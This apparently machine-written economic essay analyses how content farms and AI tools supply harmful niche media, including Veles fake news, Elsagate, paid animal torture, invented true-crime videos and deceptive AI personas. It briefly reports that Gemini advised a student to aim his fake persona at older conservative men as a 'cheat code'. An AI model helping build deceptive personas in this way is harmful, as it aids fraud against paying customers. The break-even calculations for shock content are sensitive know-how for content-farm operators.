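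People in Veles had been running sites about health food, supplements and muscle cars for years before they turned to politics. Arsov's brother tried a car site first, and Ceselkoski's students started with health and celebrities before finding that politics paid better. They then tested ads against both Trump and Clinton, and the ones against Clinton spread further and earned more. An operator quoted by CNN still posted about Clinton and Bernie Sanders now and then, but said those posts didn't pay enough.

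Arsov gave OCCRP two more reasons. For every 100 conservative Facebook groups where one could post links, there were only about 10 liberal ones. Arsov's profiles also lasted longer in the conservative groups because fewer were removed. In terms of the entry condition, conservatives offered more views and a longer account lifetime. Political motives are still possible, since Arsov is a libertarian who admires Ted Cruz and worked with two American partners, but also tried liberal content. The copycats seem to have cared only about the money.

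Ceselkoski taught students to pick a popular subject and narrow it, for example from health to diabetes, or from dogs to one breed. Narrowing the subject made readers more likely to click and share, but the aim was still a page with 500,000 to 1 million followers. The page operators had no interest in groups too small to produce traffic.

False stories helped sites stand out. Ceselkoski recommended a mix of about 80% truth and 20% falsehood. He argued that a wholly truthful site would offer nothing that ordinary news sites didn't, and that readers would see through a wholly false one. So the transgressive stories brought in clicks, and cheap, copied, mostly accurate news kept readers from leaving.

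Imitators arrived quickly. The World's *Kids in Macedonia made up and circulated many false news stories* (2016) describes diminishing returns for latecomers and predicts that many of them would go back to bogus health advice after the election. After reporters exposed the town, Google expelled the Veles sites from AdSense, its advertising service, and Facebook began to remove their pages. The brothers' operation lasted a long time for one that broke the rules: Arsov registered the first site in September 2015, and Facebook took down their pages, which had over 2 million followers, in April 2018. Some producers carried on after losing their ad accounts, but the business depended on Google and Facebook, much as email spammers depended on a handful of banks to process their sales.

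### Elsagate

While the Veles operators wrote for adults, in 2017 journalists drew attention to YouTube videos that looked like children's cartoons but put Elsa from *Frozen*, Spider-Man or Peppa Pig in violent or sexual situations. People called the affair Elsagate. Hong Kong Free Press (2018) also mentions graphic animated violence and toilet humour.

The makers published no accounts, so the cost of a typical video is unknown. Some filmed adults in costumes, and others reused the same crude animation with different characters. At an illustrative $1 per thousand views, a $300 cartoon would have needed 300,000 views to cover its cost. The makers probably saved the most on attracting viewers, because Disney had already spent heavily on making children want to watch Elsa, and they used the character without paying for it.

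People who made disturbing children's videos chose topics by looking at what children and parents already searched for. Montgomery, in *YouTube Has Deleted Hundreds Of Thousands Of Disturbing Kids' Videos*, gives "learn colors" and Elsa as examples of popular search terms they put in their titles. Since 2012, YouTube's recommendations had given a lot of weight to how long people watched, and the site played another video automatically when one finished. A three-year-old can't read a title and often doesn't know how to leave a video, so a frightening video could collect nearly as much viewing time as a pleasant one. That viewing time made YouTube more likely to recommend it to other children.

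This worked on an enormous scale. Tubefilter's *YouTube Details Its Efforts To Remove More Than 150,000 Inappropriate Children's Videos* (2017) reports that in one week YouTube closed 50 channels and deleted thousands of videos that together had received billions of views. At $1 per thousand views, every billion views would be worth $1 million. The makers wanted to reach every small child with a tablet, not just those who might particularly like to see Spider-Man hurt.

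The best-known figure from Elsagate probably covers several kinds of video. In late November, YouTube told reporters that it had closed more than 270 accounts and removed over 150,000 videos in a week, but it didn't say how many were cartoons. Hong Kong Free Press connects those figures to the cartoons. However, a news agency report, *Lewd comments cause YouTube to pull videos of children* (2017), describes the 150,000 as videos of children that had attracted lewd comments, though many of the videos were innocent in themselves. Montgomery's article is mainly about real children in distress. Wojcicki (2017), writing as YouTube's chief executive a few days later, gave a separate total of over 150,000 videos, which YouTube had removed for violent extremism over about six months.

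According to VICE News, YouTube also took ads off nearly 2 million videos and more than 50,000 channels that were falsely presented as family-friendly. It took ads off about 13 times as many videos as it deleted. YouTube had known about the genre since at least September, and Adidas, Mars and Hewlett-Packard had paused their advertising, so it seems to have responded faster to losing advertisers than to complaints.

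Elsagate videos were hard to separate from acceptable ones. YouTube (2017) noted that many mainstream cartoons for adults show characters doing things that young children shouldn't see. It age-restricted the Elsagate genre and stopped paying for it, and according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, it raised its total number of moderators to 10,000. Many of the videos came from China, where the government blocked search terms and shut down at least one company involved. The 2017 wave subsided, but AI-made successors have appeared since.

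People did make disturbing versions of cheap formats before AI, as the cost theory predicts. But all three farms followed demand that was already large and measurable. Demand Media came closest to serving small groups, with one article for each question, but only where advertisers were bidding. An unusual taste that people are ashamed to search for, or that no advertiser wants to be near, would barely have shown up in the data the farms relied on. Evidence on whether people served such tastes has to come from businesses that charge the audience.

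### What people paid for

Fiction is the easiest content to supply, since a writer needs no performers. From 2010 Amazon paid authors 70% of the price of most self-published ebooks that cost between $2.99 and $9.99, so a $2.99 story earned its author about $2 a copy. An author who takes 20 hours to write a short erotic story and wants $15 an hour needs about 150 buyers. Many authors wrote for tastes that big publishers avoided, including incest and sex with monsters. Some of these niches had many readers. Business Insider reported in 2013 that an erotic series about Bigfoot had been downloaded more than 100,000 times in a year, and that its author earned from $6,000 to more than $30,000 a month.

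Shops limited the supply. In October 2013, after the British online magazine The Kernel wrote about ebooks on rape, incest and bestiality, Amazon and other retailers removed many of them. The bookseller WHSmith took its whole website offline for a while. Authors could still write the stories just as cheaply, but they had lost the places where readers would find and buy them.

Video for rare fetishes costs more, and producers got around the small audience by selling videos made to order. In the 2017 audio series *The Butterfly Effect*, the journalist Jon Ronson interviewed people in Los Angeles who made custom videos, including one for a man who wanted women to burn his stamp collection. Performers who work alone commonly charge about $10 to $20 a minute, so a ten-minute video costs $100 to $200. A video with a crew and several performers can cost thousands.

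Many sellers also put a custom video on general sale afterwards. Suppose a video costs $300 to make and copies sell for $10, of which the seller keeps $6. Without a commission, the seller needs 50 buyers to break even. If one customer has already paid $250, the seller needs nine more. That customer in effect pays for a video that others can buy, and the seller doesn't have to guess how many other people share the taste.

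Small fetish studios had been selling staged death scenes, with actresses and fake blood, for years before the YouTube channel of women being shot appeared. The channel, by contrast, offered its videos free to anyone who came across them.

Unlike sellers of custom video, shock sites, which collect pictures and footage of real injuries and deaths, charged viewers nothing. They also paid little or nothing for content, because soldiers, police cameras and bystanders had already recorded it. Rotten.com opened in 1996. LiveLeak, which ran from 2006 to 2021 and mixed such footage with ordinary news clips, drew millions of visitors a month. Respectable advertisers stayed away, and site owners could face prosecution. One Canadian owner pleaded guilty in 2016 after posting a video of a murder. Still, the audience was big enough to keep several sites open for years. Generative AI adds little to this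 supply, because these viewers mostly want to see things that really happened.

People also paid for cruelty to animals. In June 2023 the BBC World Service exposed a network in which hundreds of customers in the United States, Britain and elsewhere paid people in Indonesia to torture and kill baby monkeys on film. The customers had found each other through YouTube and moved to private Telegram groups. Individual payments could be small. A British court later jailed two women who had taken part, each of whom had sent less than £20.

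A group can afford such a price by sharing it. If 50 members each send £10, they raise £500, around three times an average monthly wage in Indonesia. A few dozen people were therefore enough to support a supplier. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that small harmful niches went unserved because production was too expensive.

The law seems to have mattered much more than cost in the trade in "crush videos", in which women crush small animals for a fetish audience. Congress banned their sale in 1999. The Supreme Court struck the law down as too broad in 2010, and Congress passed a narrower ban within the year. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent cited the Humane Society's account that the trade had all but disappeared by 2007 and came back online after a lower court ruled against the law in 2008. The Humane Society had campaigned for the ban, so its account isn't neutral. But the cost of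 making the videos hardly changed between 1999 and 2008, so it can't explain why the trade declined and returned.

### A world without AI

Human producers already served harmful niches before generative AI. By 2020, anyone who wanted taboo fiction, gore, partisan lies or disturbing cartoons could find more than they could get through, mostly for free or for a few dollars. AI can add to this supply and make it slightly cheaper.

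Costs would probably have kept falling without AI. Demand Media's how-to articles and videos cost $10 to $20 apiece, which was already less than one of Davis's sleep documentaries, though they were also far shorter. The alternative to an AI video was often one made by a badly paid person with a camera, and very rarely one made by a film studio. AI may save only a few dollars on a plain clip that anyone would agree to make.

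The saving is much larger for material that people supplied at a high price. The best example is custom fetish video, which used to cost $100 or more per order because a performer had to be willing to make it. That price kept out anyone who was merely curious. Skilled drawing and animation for unusual sexual tastes was expensive because an artist might spend days on a single commission. If AI brings the price of either down to a dollar or two, people who would never have placed a $150 order may start buying, and sellers who lived on such orders will have to compete with customers who make their own. Paid cruelty to animals was cheap for each buyer only because many buyers shared the bill and the people they paid worked in places with low wages. It is unknown whether any of those buyers would accept an AI-generated video of a monkey instead of a real one.

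That leaves content with no supplier. Nobody could film conjoined twins who didn't exist. Nor could anyone make a convincing sexual video of a particular private person without their consent, except by secretly filming them or hiring special-effects artists at a price almost no buyer would pay. Hobbyists had been pasting faces, usually celebrities', onto nude photographs since the 1990s, but these were still images, and good ones took skill. It's hard to be sure whether anything else on this list lacked a supplier, because sellers who broke the law had reason to hide. The BBC found the monkey network only after it had been running for some time.

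## Is shocking AI video serving niches or baiting everyone?

The YouTube channel showing women being shot had more than 175,000 views, which could reflect niche demand or shock-driven reach. With niche demand, a small group enjoys this material and comes back for more, like the customers of the fetish studios that sold staged death scenes. With shock-driven reach, ordinary viewers stop scrolling for a few seconds in disbelief, and the feed counts the pause as interest and shows the video to more people.

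A channel can get the same number of views by serving a niche or by baiting everyone. It gets 100,000 views if 2,000 fans each watch 50 videos, or if 100,000 strangers each watch one. At $1 per thousand views, ads bring in $100 in both cases. But suppose the channel also sells a $10 subscription. It would earn $1,000 from subscriptions if 5% of the fans signed up, and $100 if one in 10,000 of the strangers did.

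The argument that AI lets operators serve neglected niches depends on the videos being watched mainly by fans of those niches. If most viewers have no such interest, AI has simply made it cheaper to bait the general public, much as the makers of the Elsagate cartoons used Elsa to attract any child with a tablet.

### Signs of a real niche

Repeat viewing would be the best evidence. YouTube shows only channel owners how many of their viewers have come back, so outsiders have to look for other signs.

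| Evidence | Niche demand | Shock-driven reach |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Many for the number of views, and some people pay | Few for the number of views |
| How viewers arrive | Searches, hashtags and links from other fans | Mostly the feed |
| Comments | Requests for more, in-jokes | Disgust, arguments, questions about whether it is real |
| Choice of subject | The operator sticks to one | The operator moves on when views fall |

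None of these signs is reliable on its own. Following an account is usually free, bots can leave comments, and an operator may stick to one subject out of personal taste. Payment is harder to fake, so people paying for similar material before AI is strong evidence of a niche.

The shooting channel had just over 1,000 subscribers, according to 404 Media. If 1,000 people had each watched all 27 videos once, they would account for 27,000 views, or about 15% of the channel's total. The rest came from people who hadn't subscribed, or from subscribers watching again. There is probably a niche for these videos, because people paid studios for staged death scenes, but most of the views may have come from people who happened across them.

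### Accounts devoted to one theme

404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes accounts on TikTok and X that posted only such videos. One X account posted dozens starting in mid-October 2025, most about ten seconds long. The number of posts is weak evidence that these accounts, too, serve a niche, because when a video takes a few minutes to make, somebody can post dozens before finding out whether anyone wants them.

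Two investigations of Facebook by the news site Futurism show why a single theme doesn't settle whether videos serve a niche or bait everyone. In *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, Harrison Dupré (2026) found many accounts devoted to videos of older male coaches touching young female athletes inappropriately. Some of the athletes look like teenagers, and one interviewee considers the videos abuse material. The athletes smile as though the touching were normal, and the videos do nothing to encourage outrage, which suggests an audience that finds the abuse appealing.

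Two months earlier, *Meta Is Allowing Horrifying AI-Generated Videos of Adults Beating Children* (Christian, 2026) had found a huge number of accounts devoted to violence against babies and children. In one video, a woman screams at a little girl, who begs the woman to hit her instead of a child called Noah. The melodrama gives viewers somebody to pity and somebody to hate, which suits a general audience better than a small group who enjoy cruelty. Some viewers may enjoy the cruelty anyway, but a view count would not distinguish them from people who were horrified and kept watching to see whether anyone rescued the children.

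When users reported the coach videos, Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that they did not break its rules. It reversed that decision after Futurism followed up. YouTube likewise removed the shooting channel only after a reporter asked about it. If platforms dismiss users' reports and respond to journalists, most such accounts will probably last a long time, because there are far more accounts than journalists looking for them.

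Videos that reach children are harder to classify. In May 2025 Wired reported on dozens of YouTube channels showing AI-generated cartoon gore and fetish content. Android Authority's *Cats, Minions, and body horror* (2025) summarises the findings. One channel, Go Cat, described itself as "a fun and exciting YouTube channel for kids". Videos in the genre showed cartoon cats watching gunmen kill their parents, and nuclear waste turning Minions from the *Despicable Me* films into worm-like monsters. Some clips had hundreds of thousands of views, but the comments raised suspicions that bots had inflated the numbers.

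Even repeat viewing would prove little because, as with Elsagate, small children often watch whatever plays next. Fairplay's Rachel Franz told Fortune (2026) that AI videos escalate problems YouTube already had with children. A toddler might stumble on the same grotesque cartoon that an adult with a fetish sought out. Wired found that such videos are being supplied, but not how many viewers belong to each group or what the operators earned.

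The violent fruit and vegetable videos on TikTok show the clearest signs of a niche. Pugnana traces them to a harmless-looking trend for AI soap operas in which fruits fall in love and cheat on each other. Some of the violent versions copy particular criminals and extremists. In one, a carrot kills a potato with a hammer in the manner of a drug cartel, and a commenter jokes that "AI learnt from the cartel". Another, posted with hashtags that Islamic State supporters normally use, shows a "Carrot Khalifah" promising that the Carrot State will rise again. A third account's profile refers to a neo-Nazi terrorist organisation.

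A casual viewer sees only a cruel cartoon, while people who know the original propaganda get the joke, and hashtags help them find the videos. Pugnana's group also saw commenters explaining where the source material came from. However, the group found these examples by monitoring TikTok, without counting views or taking a random sample, so the examples don't show how big the audience is. The group also doesn't think committed supporters of the organisations made the videos.

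There is also no sign that the makers earned money. The entry condition assumes that operators want a profit, but someone who finds a murderous carrot funny may make a video of one in an evening with a free generator. When a video takes only a few minutes to make, a hobbyist can supply a niche that would never support a business.

### Invented crimes, trials and wars

True Crime Case Files was a YouTube channel of more than 150 invented crimes, many of them very violent or sexual. Larson (2025) interviewed its creator, John, for the American public broadcaster NPR in *The biggest plot twist in a viral 'true crime' story?*. John had learned his formula of a scandalous affair, a brutal crime and a dramatic trial from the television programme *Dateline*. The channel gained about 100,000 subscribers, and some videos had around a million views.

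The most notorious video was a 26-minute account of a murder in Littleton, Colorado. Almost two million people watched it, according to 404 Media's *A ‘True Crime’ Documentary Series Has Millions of Views*, and some wrote to The Denver Post to ask why it hadn't covered the case. Two million is about 20 times the channel's subscriber count, so most viewers weren't subscribers. They wanted a story about a real crime and thought they were watching one. John was presenting invented crimes as real to one of the largest audiences on the internet. Luck, reporting for the British radio station LBC, found that invented crimes also drew millions of views on TikTok and Instagram.

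John calls the channel a "vegan alternative to true crime" because it satisfies people's appetite for lurid stories without exploiting a real family's grief. This defence would be stronger if viewers knew the crimes were invented and watched them instead of real ones. Charlie Shunick, whose sister was murdered in 2012, objects that fake cases take time and attention from real missing people. The emails to The Denver Post support Shunick's point, since a reporter had to call the police about a murder that never happened.

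Celebrity trials have even broader appeal, though only for a while. In the summer of 2025, a New York jury heard a sex trafficking case against the musician Sean "Diddy" Combs. Indicator identified 26 YouTube channels that used AI and false claims to attract viewers interested in the trial. They had posted about 900 videos on Combs in a year and drawn nearly 70 million views, an average of about 78,000 per video. At $1 per thousand views, the average video would bring in $78, more than the $60 it costs to make a documentary for Adavia Davis's network.

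One of the channels, Pak Gov Update, used to post about public pensions in Pakistan, and its best pension video had 18,000 views. After it switched to covering Combs, a video with an invented quotation from the rapper Jay-Z got 113,000. Storyboard18's *Diddy drama goes viral! AI-powered YouTube videos fuel misinformation boom* mentions another channel that had covered African politics. People who follow Pakistani pensions are unlikely to have been an unserved market for gossip about Combs, so the operators seem to have dropped their old audiences for a bigger one.

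Indicator also found 24 channels that mostly posted invented courtroom scenes or footage from police body cameras. They had over 1.7 billion views in total, or about 70 million each. Indicator calls this a thriving niche, using the word as people in the trade often do, to mean a genre. An audience that large would have been worth serving without AI.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (March 2026) describes 26 channels in English and Russian that combined real war news with invented events, such as the destruction of the Ukrainian port in Mykolaiv. DFRLab linked the channels through duplicate videos, similar names and posting schedules that stopped and restarted together. The channels had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, over a billion on a single channel. Some accounts were created years before the network became active, so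 the total may include views of older, unrelated videos.

In summer and autumn 2025, several of the channels concentrated on the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan. By winter they had dropped it and switched to Ukraine at about the same time, though some had rarely mentioned Ukraine before. Some later moved on to unrest in Iran. Channels meant to serve people who cared about the first conflict would have had little reason to leave it. DFRLab thinks the pattern fits an operator testing subjects to see which gets the strongest response.

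The network had nearly 2 million subscribers, or about one for every 900 views, while the shooting channel had about one for every 175. That fits the idea that the shooting channel had keener viewers, but the comparison is rough because a channel that runs for years collects more views per subscriber than one that YouTube removes early.

### Views and income

Most of these investigations counted views because view counts are public. Only two of the operators have described their earnings. John told Larson that the crime videos earned enough to live on, and Futurism reports that he worked on the channel full-time. Michelle (2026), in *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month*, describes a writer in Mississippi who claims to earn over $10,000 a month from fictional, AI-assisted Facebook posts intended to spark outrage. Both earnings claims are self-reported, and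 people whose posts earned nothing are less likely to be interviewed.

The table compares the largest audience figures with what they would be worth at an illustrative $1 per thousand views.

| Operation | Views | Value at $1 per thousand | Evidence of real income |
|---|---|---|---|
| War coverage, 26 channels | Over 1.8 billion | $1.8 million | Ads ran on the videos |
| Invented legal and police videos, 24 channels | Over 1.7 billion | $1.7 million | Unknown |
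| Combs trial, 26 channels | Nearly 70 million | $70,000 | YouTube stopped paying at least one channel on this subject |
| One true-crime video | Almost 2 million | $2,000 | Creator says the channel paid a living |
| Shootings, one channel | Over 175,000 | $175 | Unknown |

DFRLab could not tell whether the war channels received a share of the revenue from those ads. The demonetised channel, Celeb Buzz, is better evidence, because YouTube can only withdraw payment from a channel that qualified for it. Celeb Buzz had gained more than a million views in three weeks, worth about $1,000 at the same rate.

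Other platforms may pay much less. 404 Media, investigating people who make AI videos of disasters, found Instagram rates of about $100 to $120 per million views, or 10 to 12 cents per thousand. One account drew roughly 94 million views in about a day. If Instagram had paid for every view, the account would have earned about $9,400 to $11,300. Another account, which posted about the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, advertised a $19.99 course that promised students $5,000 a month. Selling the course to 250 people would bring its owner about $5,000.

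The Mississippi writer's claim is plausible given how Facebook pays. *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) reports that Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025. In March 2026, Facebook said payments would depend more on how long people watch and how deeply they engage. A story that makes people angry enough to argue in the comments can therefore earn more than one they merely like. At $1 per thousand views, earning $10,000 a month requires 10 million monthly views, which is a mass audience.

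Both operators who describe an income sought a broad audience. The people behind the coach, strangling and child-beating accounts have not published what they earn. Some may earn nothing, and others may be making money in ways that view counts don't show.

Operators can also use shock to find a niche. Some who run AI personas post fake photos of them with celebrities to attract buyers for nude images. 404 Media found pictures of such personas in bed with the basketball player LeBron James and with Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. These pictures might catch almost anyone's attention, but the operator makes money if only a tiny fraction of viewers pay, so a post can draw millions of views and still be aimed at a small paying audience.

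### Finding a taboo by trial and error

An operator can make something for an audience without first knowing that the audience exists. A feed shows a new video to some people and, if enough of them keep watching, to more. The operator can post videos on many themes, see which ones do well and make more of those.

Suppose each theme has a chance q of working, a test costs t, and a theme that works brings in a profit of W. Another test is worth making if

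q × W > t

If a fraction q of themes work and each test costs t, finding one that works takes 1/q tests on average and costs t/q. If one theme in 50 works, the search costs $150,000 at $3,000 a test. At $2 a test it costs $100, so the operator can profitably look for a theme that will earn only $800. Cheaper production therefore helps operators find profitable themes as well as supply them.

John's earlier videos were parodies of Hallmark romances, labelled as AI. John recalls that the best got perhaps 20 views, though Futurism gives a little over 100 each. Around Thanksgiving 2023, John switched to lurid crimes without a label and was soon posting two or three times a week. John blames the label for the earlier failure, but the genre changed at the same time and the software was improving, so the comparison can't show which change raised the views. An operator only needs to notice that one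 kind of video gets 20 views and another gets a million. Gizmodo's *An AI-Generated ‘True Crime’ Series Has Millions of Views* notes, however, that some of the crime videos had only a few hundred.

The same process can lead to mockery of a minority. In late 2025, when many Americans were worried about losing their food benefits, AI videos of Black women shouting about their benefit cards spread on TikTok. The Root quotes Jeremy Carrasco, who traced some of them to an account that had published eight other posts without success and then stopped for three months. Racism may have been part of the motive, but the account's history also fits someone who kept changing the subject until something worked.

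Trial and error leads creators to whatever holds attention, which can be cruelty but can also be something harmless. A creator called Garilao told Michigan Public (2025) that income from AI cat videos jumped in May 2025 after the videos began to include "Italian brainrot" characters, such as a shark in Nike sneakers. Before the American election of 2024, some Facebook pages suddenly switched from unrelated, harmless posts to AI images of things that Elon Musk had supposedly invented. The researcher Kai-Cheng Yang told PolitiFact that the operators were probably just looking for themes that would attract attention.

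Operators can speed up the search by running tests in parallel. Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, describe an "account matrix", in which a creator manages several or even dozens of accounts aimed at different countries. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) studied a network that relied on volume. Its 340 Facebook pages, run largely from Vietnam, published 355,296 posts from the start of 2025, including 3,919 on one day in May 2026. The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, or about 270 each. The pages sent readers to websites with ads and attached the same invented story to politicians from opposing parties.

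Buying an existing channel can also save time. *Chameleon Channels*, a draft study described by Indicator, covers YouTube channels that changed owners or subjects. A channel with subscribers may already qualify for payment, so its new owner can test a theme without building an audience from scratch.

Operators learn from each other too. In *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, Koebler (2024) found that creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines were learning to make bizarre AI images from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram. Drecksler summarises a Guardian report about a woman in West Java, Indonesia, who posts AI images and questions about Islam in Facebook groups for admirers of the Australian politician Pauline Hanson and the American activist Charlie Kirk. She doesn't follow either country's politics or know who leads them, and she can provoke the groups' members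 for money without knowing what they believe. She finds the groups through Facebook's recommendations and chats where creators discuss which ones pay best.

This kind of search finds videos that shock a broad audience much more easily than videos that serve a small niche. Suppose a feed shows a new video to 300 people chosen at random. If one person in five stops to stare, the video gets about 60 long views and the feed shows it more widely. If instead one person in 1,000 loves it and everyone else scrolls past, there is only about a 26% chance that the 300 include even one fan. The video fails, and the operator concludes that nobody wanted it. A feed with data on who likes similar videos will do better than chance, but it will have little data on a new taste.

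Because production is cheap, the operator can keep trying. Ten videos on the same theme would reach 3,000 people and have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one fan. The three or so fans expected in that audience would not visibly change the view count. But if one of them writes to offer $50 for a particular video, the operator has found a customer whom the feed would not have identified.

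## What do AI personas earn, and from whom?

People who run AI personas seldom disclose their finances. The fullest public account comes from "Sam" (a pseudonym), a 22-year-old medical student in northern India who ran an American persona called Emily Hart in early 2026. Ej Dickson reported the story for Wired, and Dickson and Sam both appear in *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*, an episode of a KQED podcast about internet culture.

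### Emily Hart

Sam wanted money for travel, protein powder and a possible move to the United States. He had already tried fitness coaching, selling study notes and making AI videos based on the game Roblox. He said part-time student jobs paid about a dollar an hour, so working four hours a day would earn him barely $100 a month. Then he noticed an AI-generated blonde soldier on Instagram, pictured with Donald Trump, whose posts got a huge number of likes.

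Sam's first persona was Indian, but Google's chatbot, Gemini, made her look fake, and he decided that Indian men wouldn't pay much. Generic pictures of attractive women also attracted little interest. According to Latin Times, Gemini warned that a generic model would be "competing with a million other models". ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), citing Wired, reports that the chatbot suggested a conservative niche. It called this a "cheat code", on the grounds that older conservative men in the United States often had more money to spend and were more loyal. Google responded that Gemini is designed not to favour any ideology.

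Emily Hart became a nurse who loved beer, ice fishing and guns. She posed in bikinis and a red "Make America Great Again" cap, with captions demanding the deportation of "all illegals". Sam opened her Instagram account in January and took three weeks to get the first 1,000 followers. A week later he had 14,000 to 15,000 followers and 20 million views. One of his methods, similar to Davis's spider, was to flash a swimsuit picture so quickly that men replayed the video to see it. Liberals who came to argue also helped the posts spread, though they weren't the ones paying.

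Instagram paid Sam nothing. OnlyFans, the best-known subscription site for adult content, bans fully synthetic personas, so he sold explicit pictures on Fanvue. He also sold T-shirts that mocked Democrats. KQED reports that he made a few thousand dollars within days. Customers also tipped $10 or $20 for a reply to a message, which baffled Sam because he had never seen anyone tip in India.

AI removed the need for a performer, and Fanvue's software could write the replies, but Sam still had to do the unpleasant part of a performer's job, which was looking at what customers sent. Some sent explicit videos of themselves, and others wrote about miserable marriages or the death of a parent. Dickson thinks Sam felt guilty about deceiving them and burned out fast.

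In February Instagram removed the account for "fraudulent" activity. A linked Facebook account was still up when Wired published its article in April.

### What the account probably made

The dates limit how much Emily Hart could have earned. If Sam opened the account on 1 January and Instagram removed it on 28 February, it existed for 59 days and took the first 21 to reach 1,000 followers. It therefore had a sizeable audience for little more than five weeks. Sam's "few thousand dollars a month" probably means a few thousand dollars in total, unless many subscribers kept paying after the Instagram account was removed.

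NDTV quotes Sam as saying the work took 30 to 50 minutes a day. The table compares one month's income with 59 days of work and treats all the income as if it came through Fanvue.

| | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $2,000 | $5,000 | Sam's claim of "a few thousand dollars a month" |
| Fanvue's share | −$400 | −$1,000 | Assumption: 20% |
| AI tools | −$100 | −$100 | Assumption |
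| Sam's time | −$50 | −$30 | Sam's claims: 50 or 30 minutes a day, at a local wage of $1 an hour |
| Profit | $1,450 | $3,870 | |

Sam made $30 to $130 an hour before subtracting anything for his own time, compared with $1 in a student job. But the income, the hours and the student wage are all his own claims, and his figures for views conflict. He told Wired that every reel (a short Instagram video) got 3 million, 5 million or 10 million views. He told KQED that his reels normally got 200 or 300 views, and those with the flashed picture got 10,000 to 50,000. He may have had different weeks in mind, but he can't be right that every reel got millions of views.

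ThePrint also quotes a sceptic on X who said the account had 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes per post. Instagram had removed the original account by the time Wired's article came out, so the sceptic may have been looking at the Facebook account or an imitation.

The income is still believable because it requires so few customers. Sam could have made $3,000 from 300 people who each paid $10, or from 100 who each paid $10 and added a $20 tip. Three hundred customers would be one in 50 of his followers, and about one for every 67,000 of his 20 million views. The $3,000 works out to 15 cents per thousand views, slightly more than the 10 to 12 cents Instagram paid the makers of AI disaster videos, and Sam did not have to qualify for a payment programme.

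### The customers

The first messages came from Trump supporters who Sam thought were in their sixties and seventies. Men in Germany and Switzerland wrote later. Sam says many of the people who paid didn't mind when he told them Emily Hart was artificial. Two or three replied that they had already guessed, but would support her because she supported Trump.

Dickson believes that most customers didn't care whether Emily Hart was real and were paying to feel close to a beautiful woman who agreed with them about everything. If so, Emily Hart was more like a romance novel than a fraud. But Sam says the disclosure came after the first payment and some customers kept asking whether she was real, so at least a few probably paid because they had been fooled.

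Sam also tried a liberal version, with dyed red hair, a nose ring and a coffee cup in Bushwick, a fashionable part of Brooklyn. It flopped, and commenters called it AI slop and left. Sam, a liberal who had just sold T-shirts to conservatives, attributes this to liberals being cleverer. Dickson offers two other explanations: Sam put less work into the liberal woman's character, and online Trump supporters have a much more recognisable style, with flags, trucks and red caps that a picture can convey at once. One success and one failure aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

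Human performers could have served these customers, but few seem to have been willing to combine nude pictures with political posts. Dickson names Brandi Love, a pornographic actress who is a vocal Trump supporter but seldom posts about politics. A real woman who made her living by selling nude pictures and calling for mass deportation would have to live with the reputation, and would probably want extra pay for it. Sam paid no such premium, since he didn't hold the opinions and nobody knew his name.

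Emily Hart is weaker evidence that AI makes tiny audiences profitable, because Sam found a distinctive way to advertise to a very large group. More than 77 million Americans voted for Trump in 2024, and he needed a few hundred of them. Most of the harm fell on people who weren't his customers. His posts encouraged contempt for immigrants and transgender people, and he wrote them only because they got attention.

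### How low wages shrink the break-even audience

An American student could also have made money from Emily Hart. At $20 an hour, Sam's 30 to 50 hours of work would have cost $600 to $1,000, leaving a profit of roughly $500 to $3,300. The local wage matters more for personas that attract fewer people.

Running an established persona for 40 minutes a day takes 20 hours a month. Suppose tools cost $50 a month and the operator keeps $8 from each subscriber. An operator who values an hour at $1 then has monthly costs of $70 and needs nine subscribers to cover them. One who values an hour at $20 has costs of $450 and needs 57. A taste shared by a dozen paying customers can therefore be worth serving for an operator in northern India but not for one in Ohio.

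Low wages also make a failed persona less expensive. Testing a persona for three weeks takes 14 hours of work. Including $50 for tools, the test costs $64 in India and $330 in the United States. If a successful persona brings in $2,000 after later costs, the Indian operator comes out ahead when more than one persona in 31 succeeds, while the American needs about one in six. This may partly explain why so many operators live in poorer countries, as the Veles site owners did.

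Wages in India were low long before 2026, but Sam lacked a way to pass as an American woman. Romance scammers had done it for years with stolen photographs, but they couldn't make new pictures of the same woman, such as one of her ice fishing. Sam knew something about American life from *Friends* and *Grand Theft Auto*, and used Gemini for the rest, including the name.

### Disability

Some operators target much narrower tastes than a preference for conservative blondes. 404 Media found a network of accounts that gave women's faces the features of Down syndrome. It connected the accounts through their shared biographies and videos and, in some cases, shared payment pages. It also found personas with amputated limbs.

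One account with more than 130,000 followers used Down syndrome content to promote an adults-only site. Its owner, who went by "Sara", told CBS News, "Yeah, I make good money from it." If one follower in 1,000 subscribed and Sara kept $8 a month from each, the account would bring in about $1,040 a month. It would bring in about $20,800 at the rate of one in 50 estimated for Emily Hart. The lower figure seems more likely, because many people follow such accounts for heartwarming stories rather than nude pictures.

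Few human performers could have competed with the Down syndrome personas. Adults with Down syndrome have relationships and sex lives, but some can't give informed consent to selling explicit images, and a producer who filmed them would risk prosecution and disgrace. The operators avoided filming them by altering videos of other women, which they took without paying.

Women with amputated limbs were selling pictures to admirers decades before generative AI, so unlike the other personas, the amputee personas mainly undercut existing sellers.

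People with Down syndrome are harmed too. *AI Harms Disabled People* (Grace Dow Writes, 2025) reports that Alex Bolden, who has Down syndrome and works for the National Down Syndrome Society, spent years gaining 24,000 Instagram followers. Some impersonators gained as many in a few months. Bolden objects to people stealing "our stories just to get attention online". Another account, with more than 100,000 followers and a face that showed signs of AI, claimed to be raising money for the society. The society told CBS News that it didn't know the person and hadn't asked for help. People who donated through that account may have lost money, even if they had no interest in nude pictures.

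### Borrowed fame

The personas that Indicator found posing with celebrities sell ordinary nude pictures of attractive young women. Human performers supply these in vast quantities, so operators struggle to get noticed among them.

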